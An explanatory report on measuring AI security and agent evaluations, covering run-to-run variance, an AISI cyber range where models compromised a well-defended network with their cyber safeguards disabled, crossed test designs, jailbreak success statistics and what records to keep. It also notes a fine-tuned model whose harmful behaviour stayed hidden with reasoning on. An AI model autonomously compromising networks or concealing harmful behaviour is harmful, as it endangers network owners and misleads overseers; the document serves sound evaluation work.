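An agent's score also varies when nothing in the set-up has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked SWE-bench problems. The study tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

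The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Detecting a real change of two points typically takes about nine runs of each version.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the point at which two attempts at the same problem first differed, but it did not make the scores more stable. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in an attempt.

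Such a small difference can decide the outcome because an agent acts on what it has just written. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts at a problem in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same. Then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in one attempt, and to check the source code in general in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code and solved the problem.

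The number of attempts allowed also has a large effect on the success rate. In one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. For a security test, the 52.9% figure may be the most relevant, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore incomplete.

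Extra memory raised Anthropic's SWE-bench score by 1.54 points, which is less than the gap between the best and worst runs in each of the 12 combinations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so solving or missing one task changes a run's score by 1.1 points.

### Extra starting access in the Zero Energy range

The environment can also give an agent an unintended advantage. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates a fictional company's well-defended network, and AISI planted no weaknesses in it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every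 time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers at the edge of the network. AISI had meant them to complete that stage.

AISI acknowledges, among the test's limits, that the error gave the models a better starting position than intended. It still concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber capability. That conclusion is reasonable for the internal network, where the models still had to get past strong defences on their own. The perfect success rates are weaker evidence about an attack from outside, because the models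 did not have to get past the outer computers.

The comparison between the three models is more robust. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same misconfigured router, it had the same advantage and still failed, so the misconfiguration cannot explain why the newer models did so much better.

Zero Energy differed from a real company's network in other ways too. AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows defences, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Isolating the test this way therefore removed some of the protection that the test was supposed to include. The range also had security updates only from before September 2026, and nobody responded to alarms.

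The time allowed also mattered. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Under an eight-hour limit like the one in Terminal-Bench 4.0, neither model could have succeeded in more than half of its runs, and a reader might have concluded that the network was fairly secure.

Correcting the router would make the test harder. If a later model then succeeded less often than GPT-6.2 Astra, it might be a weaker attacker, or the harder test might explain the difference. To find out, AISI would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra again on the corrected range, at roughly $168 per run if the new runs took about as long. Even then, the model might not be quite the same, because AISI tested a pre-release version in November.

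## Designing a repeat test that separates model from environment

Running GPT-6.2 Astra again on a corrected range would give AISI one part of a crossed design. In a full crossed design, testers run both the old and the new model in both the old and the new environment, four combinations in all. An ordinary repeat covers only two of these, because both the model and the environment have changed since the original test.

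These invented attack success rates show what the other two cells add:

| | Old environment | New environment | Effect of environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 17% | +5 points |
| New model | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Effect of new model | −2 points | −2 points | |

An ordinary repeat would compare the old model's 12% attack success rate in the old environment with the new model's 15% in the new environment, making the new model look 3 points worse. But in either environment, attacks succeed 2 points less often against the new model than against the old one. The new environment raised both models' rates by 5 points, which hid the improvement.

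Two models may also respond differently to a new environment, which statisticians call an interaction. If the new model's rate in the new environment were 20%, it would be 2 points better than the old model in one environment and 3 points worse in the other. The tester would then have to report both differences, because their average would not describe either environment.

The tester must first decide which parts count as the model. A chat template that the developer publishes with the weights usually belongs to the model, while the inference engine, GPU, harness and scorer belong to the environment. A test of a commercial API compares two services rather than two sets of weights.

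It is best to run new tests for all four cells, in mixed order over the same few days, even if the tester already has a result for the old model in the old environment. The new result for that cell should match the archived one, apart from random variation. If it doesn't, something in the "old" environment has changed without the tester noticing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) uses a similar check called a null test, in which two samples of the same model should show no difference.

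### Attempts needed to detect a 2-point difference

Chance alone can easily produce a gap of 2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for judging such gaps. With 500 attempts per cell, the standard error of the difference between the two models in the old environment is:

```
√( 0.12 × 0.88 / 500  +  0.10 × 0.90 / 500 )  =  0.020, or 2.0 points
```

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the new model could be anything from 5.9 points better to 1.9 points worse. If it really is 2 points better, a test of this size has only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

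Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five. At the 5% significance level, the number of attempts per cell is:

```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02²  ≈  3,800
```

The crossed design needs fewer attempts per cell because it measures the difference between the models twice. If the difference is the same in both environments, averaging the two measurements reduces the number needed to about 2,300 per cell. The effect of the environment is larger, so it is easier to detect. With 500 attempts per cell, its 95% interval is 2 to 8 points, so the tester would know that the environment had raised the rates but not yet which model was better. Interactions are harder to detect. The estimated interaction in the example is zero, but with the same number of attempts its 95% interval is −6 to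 6 points.

### Matched prompts and repeated prompts

These calculations assume that every attempt uses a different, independently chosen prompt. Testers need fewer attempts if they send the same prompts in every cell and compare the results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. Some prompts work against almost any model and others against none, and a matched comparison cancels out this variation.

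The saving depends on how often the two models agree. Here are two ways in which 500 prompts could produce rates of 12% and 10%:

| | Moderate agreement | Close agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on both models | 30 | 45 |
| Succeeds on old model only | 30 | 15 |
| Succeeds on new model only | 20 | 5 |
| Fails on both | 420 | 435 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −4.8 to +0.8 points | −3.7 to −0.3 points |
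| Prompts needed for 80% power | about 2,000 | about 800 |

The models' results in the middle column have a correlation of about 0.5, which roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third at that correlation, but the paper's formula gives a half. Attacks such as GCG write a different prompt for each model, so the tester can match only the forbidden requests that the attacks start from, and the models' results will probably agree less often.

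Sending the same prompt many times is no substitute for testing many prompts. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 38 times each, for 3,800 attempts. If 12 of the prompts always succeed and 88 always fail, the repeats add nothing, and the test contains only 100 independent results. Real prompts are usually less extreme, so repeats add some information. Miller calculates that if the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

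The analysis also has to treat related attempts as a group. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test. A tester who ignored the grouping would have overestimated the independent data about ninefold. Jerry Kaplan applies the same principle to rewording, counting 180 test questions that paraphrase 30 originals as 30 units.

Software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for matched and grouped comparisons. MLflow's documentation describes an add-on that matches the samples in two logs from Inspect, AISI's open-source test framework, and runs significance tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate both each question's difficulty and each model's performance. Such a regression could also include the environment, which suits a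 crossed design.

### When a cell is missing

Testers often can't run all four cells. An old inference engine may not support the new model, or a provider may have withdrawn the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5-preview during the AIRTBench experiment.

If the new model won't run in the old environment, the tester can still use the other three cells to split the change into an environment part and a model part. The old model's result rises 5 points between the old environment and the new one, from 12% to 17%. In the new environment, the new model's result is 15%, 2 points below the old model's. Without the fourth cell, the tester can't tell whether the environment affects both models equally, but that may not matter if nobody will use the new model in the old environment.

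If the old model is gone but the old environment survives, the tester can run the new model in both environments and compare its 10% in the old one with the archived 12%. That comparison relies on an old result that nobody can recheck. With only the archived 12% and the new 15%, the tester can't separate the model's effect from the environment's and needs other evidence.

An open-weight reference model can help separate changes in the target model from changes in the environment. The tester keeps the reference model's files and runs it alongside every test. Suppose its rate was 20% in the old environment and is 25% in the new one. Subtracting that 5-point rise from the target's 3-point rise leaves a 2-point drop, which suggests that the new target is 2 points better than the old one.

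The subtraction works only if the environment affects the reference model and the target equally. That is a strong assumption. In Pape and colleagues' jailbreak test, the choice of engine affected a DeepSeek model but not Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted nearly every attack. A model that resistant is poor at revealing changes, so a reference model with a moderate attack success rate is better, and two or three different models are better still. The subtraction also adds uncertainty. With 500 attempts for each of the four rates, the 95% interval extends almost 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the target is a commercial model, a reference model on the tester's own server can reveal changes in the harness or scorer but not in the provider's software.

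Rescoring stored replies, as garak users can after an upgrade, isolates the effect of changing the scorer. If the old scorer counted 60 of the 500 original replies as successes and the new one counts 80, the new scorer raises the success rate on those replies by 4 percentage points. The tester should also run the old scorer on the new replies, because the two scorers may disagree more about one model's style than the other's. Rescoring can't show whether the new environment would have changed the replies.

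If the old model still runs, the tester can replace one layer of the environment at a time and repeat the test after each change. The results might be:

```
old environment           12%
+ new client library      12%
+ new inference engine    13%
+ new scorer              17%
```

This is the most direct way to find the cause, but every step needs a large sample. With 500 attempts per step, the 1-point rise after the engine change could easily be chance. The order of the changes can also matter if a new scorer misclassifies only the replies from the new engine. Dependencies also limit which layers the tester can change separately. If a new engine needs a newer version of torch, which needs a newer CUDA, the tester has to replace all three together and can't tell which one had the effect.

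### What to save from the original test

All these methods depend on material that the tester saved during the original test:

| Save | Purpose in a later test |
|---|---|
| Model's dated version or file hash, provider, dates of the test | Identify the old target |
| Final prompts, system prompt, chat template, sampling and reasoning settings | Send the same attacks in the same way |
| Container image and digest, lock file, harness commit, patches | Restore the old software |
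| Inference engine, GPU, driver, processor type, memory and time limits | Rebuild or vary the layers outside the image |
| Every reply, failed request and tool output | Rescore replies, and tell failures from refusals |
| Scorer's code, weights or judge model, its instructions and each verdict | Separate a new scorer from a new target |
| Reference model's files and results | Estimate the effect of the environment |

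Reasoning settings are easy to overlook. Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but its behaviour with reasoning off worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A tester who compared an old run with reasoning on to a new run with it off could mistake the changed setting for a changed model.

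Inspect saves much of this automatically. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log has fields for the model and its settings, the dataset, the scorers, the container configuration, package versions and the Git commit, including whether the code had unsaved changes. It also records each conversation and any case where another model answered instead of the requested one. The package field's description does not specify which packages are covered, and the main record has no field for the GPU, driver or operating system. A tester can add these, along with the image digest and lock file, to the log's free-form metadata.

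According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors. The option `--log-model-api` saves all of them. Saving them is worth the storage in a security test because the raw request shows whether a client library has moved or altered part of the prompt.

PyRIT stores each message in a database. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_models* lists fields for the original prompt, the prompt after any converters have changed it, hashes of the data and the linked scores. A tester can therefore resend the converted prompts without running the converters again. Microsoft also tells contributors to include the PyRIT version in any new type of database entry. Garak's reports hold enough for rescoring but not for rebuilding the environment. Promptfoo users need to keep both the generated attacks and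 the configuration that produced them.

### Official guidance on records

Official guidance calls for many of the same records but covers the underlying software and hardware in less detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft warns that differences in prompt format or in a task's environment "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis may not cover. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also have testers vary the environment deliberately, for example by introducing API errors and changing data formats. This would measure how sensitive a system is to its environment, but it would not show what had changed between two particular tests.

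In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the draft. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the target and any judge model, and to record the model version, provider, code commit and test settings. It also warns that quantization, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model unnoticed, and suggests checking a small sample against published scores. Its list of things to record omits package versions, GPUs and drivers.

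The guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, but most of its advice on records still applies to security tests. A private set of attacks may have no published scores, in which case a reference model could serve the same purpose.

### What a crossed design costs

The design is fairly cheap to run on a chatbot. Four cells of 2,000 prompts need 8,000 replies, which would cost $80 at an assumed one cent to generate and score each reply. Keeping an old environment usable is likely to be the main expense.

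Agent tests can cost far more. At the $168 per run that AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, four cells of 500 runs each would cost $336,000. Twelve runs per cell would cost about $8,000 but could detect only very large differences. If all 12 runs succeeded in one cell, the difference from another cell would be statistically significant only if seven or fewer succeeded there.

A tester with a small budget can start with rescoring and a reference model, then run the missing cells if either suggests that the environment has changed. Skipping these checks because the old and new rates are similar is risky, since a new environment that adds 5 points to the rate would hide a model improvement of the same size.

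### Testing the deployed system or a frozen copy

One could object that a frozen copy is the wrong thing to test because customers and attackers encounter the current system. In its report AI 800-4, NIST (2026) considers monitoring after deployment necessary to check that systems work as expected and to track drift. In June 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security.

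Hosted models are worth retesting because their behaviour can change. Jerry Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, so the first results would have been a poor guide to the later service.

The objection is right about which result matters. In the invented example, a company deciding whether to release the new model in the new environment needs the 15%, not the 10% from an environment its customers will never use. But a test's environment also includes the scorer, which customers never encounter. If new serving software caused the 5-point rise, the product has become easier to attack, but if the new scorer caused 4 of the 5 points, the product has hardly changed.

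Testers can update the target's serving software, system prompt and safeguards to match the deployed system, while keeping the scorer and a core set of attacks fixed. They still need to add new attacks as real attackers find them. If they run both the old and new sets on the same system when they switch, they can see how much of any jump in the attack success rate comes from the new attacks.
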